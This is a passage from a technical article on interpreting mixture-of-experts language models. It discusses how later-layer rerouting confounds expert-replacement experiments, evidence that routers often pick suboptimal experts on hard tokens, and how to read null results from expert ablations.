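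Here $h$ and $g_i$ are the hidden state and gate values without the example, and $h'$ and $g_i'$ are the values with it. In three models, adding the first part to every mixture-of-experts layer changed 3.1% to 4.0% of the predicted tokens. Random vectors of the same length caused 58% to 74% as many changes, so most of the effect did not depend on which experts had gained or lost weight. The second part had a much larger advantage over random vectors of its own length.

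### Later layers choose different experts

Changing an expert in one layer alters the hidden state that later routers receive, so they may select different experts. The measured effect therefore includes both the changed expert's contribution and the effects of this rerouting.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how often replacing experts changes which experts later layers select. At the last token of multiple-choice questions, they replaced one selected expert in each of two or three layers and recorded the change in the logit difference between two answers. At least one other later layer selected different experts in 91.5% of cases in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 83.5% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B.

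When they repeated the replacements with the later selections fixed, the average effect was still 91% and 93% of its original size. Rerouting could still have changed the individual effects, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the average. For example, if two replacements each have an effect of 0.10 with fixed selections, and rerouting changes these to 0.16 and 0.04, the average is still 0.10.

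In Qwen3.6, allowing later layers to reroute changed the effect of a replacement by 0.058 on average, more than half the average effect of 0.108. In Gemma 4, the average change was 0.123 and the average effect was 0.401. Rerouting can therefore matter a great deal for a claim about one expert on one question.

Rerouting in later layers also makes methods that use gradients to predict an intervention's effect, without carrying it out, less accurate. A gradient describes how the output responds to a small, smooth change, but the output can jump when one expert replaces another. When Xu and colleagues fixed the later selections in Qwen3.6, the average error of one such method fell from 0.055 to 0.0002. Measuring gradients at four times as many points hardly helped while later layers could still reroute. Their method adds an estimate of the effect of rerouting, which reduced the error by 60%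 to 63% in Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% in Gemma 4, depending on the questions.

Changes outside the experts can also alter routes. In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) simulated storing OLMoE's attention data at lower precision and attributed about 31% of the resulting damage to changed routes.

The later selections can be left free to show how the model behaves without the expert, or fixed to better estimate what the expert itself contributes. Even when they are fixed, later gate weights and attention can change.

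### The chosen route may not be the best one

Interpreting a forced route is harder if the router's own choice was a poor one. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, compared the selected experts with 32 alternative sets of the same size, sampled from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. They used correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems and measured the probability that each route gave to the next token of the solution. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found:

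| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Selected route is the best of 33 | Probability with selected route | Probability with best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Up to 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On the hardest tokens, the best alternative raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. The corresponding increases in GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE were 11.8, 24.9 and 20.8 points.

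These gaps overstate how much a better router could gain. The researchers picked the best of 33 routes after seeing the right token, which a router cannot do. Among that many routes, some will favour the token by luck. The router's own choice was the best route less often than the 3% expected by chance, but it was among the best ten in 36.7% of cases, slightly more than the expected 30.3%. On these tokens, it seems to be about as good as a typical alternative.

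Yoon and colleagues explain this by how routers learn. If $C$ is the prediction error, $s_j$ is the logit of expert $j$ and $y$ is the layer's combined expert output, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j}=\begin{cases}g_j\,\nabla_y C\cdot\bigl(E_j(x)-y\bigr)&\text{if expert } j \text{ ran,}\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An expert that did not run gets no signal from the prediction error, even if it would have done better than the experts that ran. Load balancing may make it run more often, but does not account for which tokens it would help.

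To test whether the models could learn better routes, they retrained only the last layer's router to prefer better alternatives on difficult tokens. This slightly increased the share of competition problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B solved within a given number of attempts. On the original solutions, however, the gap on Qwen3's hardest tokens grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The experiment supports the claim that some errors come from routing, but not the claim that better routing could close most of the gap.

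Tian and colleagues found that selected experts match a token's hidden state better than other experts do. This is compatible with poor choices on hard tokens, because a good match to the hidden state does not guarantee a good prediction of the next token.

The selected expert is therefore not always the one that does the job best, and its label may still be right even if forcing another expert improves the answer. The most common tokens raise a different problem, because swapping experts in the last layer would usually change very little. On almost four fifths of these tokens, the alternatives gave the right token an average probability above 0.9.

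### How to read a null result

When removing an expert has no measurable effect, the expert may still do what its label says. Four explanations are worth checking.

Removing one expert may not change the answer if other experts supply the same contribution. For example, if two modules can both add, only removing them together changes the answer. The results from OLMoE's early layers make this redundancy a plausible explanation for why removing one expert in one layer had no effect in the religion experiment. Removing the whole path would be a more sensitive test, with a matched path as the control.

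Other parts of the network may compensate for a module's removal. Unlike redundant parts, they make up for the loss only after it has happened. Researchers have found such backups among the attention heads of ordinary Transformers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find them by removing the main component and then looking for others whose removal matters more than before. In a mixture-of-experts model, one can also keep the later expert selections as they were before the removal. If the removal then has an effect that it didn't have when the selections could change, rerouting had been compensating for the loss.

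A model can appear to repair itself after a component is removed without responding in a new way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some components already act as counterweights in the intact model. If a counterweight opposes another component in proportion to that component's output, removing the output also reduces the opposition, which offsets part of the loss.

**A ceiling** may hide a substantial loss when the model already gives the answer a probability near 100%. In the clock-time experiment, the model gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98% before the removal. If removing an expert lowered the log-odds by 2, the probability would fall only to 99.85%. From 50%, the same loss would lower it to 12%. Using harder prompts, or measuring log-odds instead of probability, makes such losses easier to see.

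The expert may do something other than what its label says. To check this, one can measure the change in all next-token probabilities, not only those of the labelled words. If the probabilities of other words change and those of the labelled words don't, the label is probably wrong. If none change, the expert may be redundant or may contribute nothing, like the idle experts in the network that Wang, Gong and colleagues constructed.

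The size of the uncertainty matters too. The religion interval makes a selective loss of more than about 0.6 percentage points unlikely, but smaller losses are still possible. Religion words are rare in most contexts, so even a small loss in percentage points could be a large fraction of their probability. It also helps to include an intervention known to work, as Du and colleagues did by replacing hidden states. If that intervention has no effect either, the test was probably too weak to detect one.
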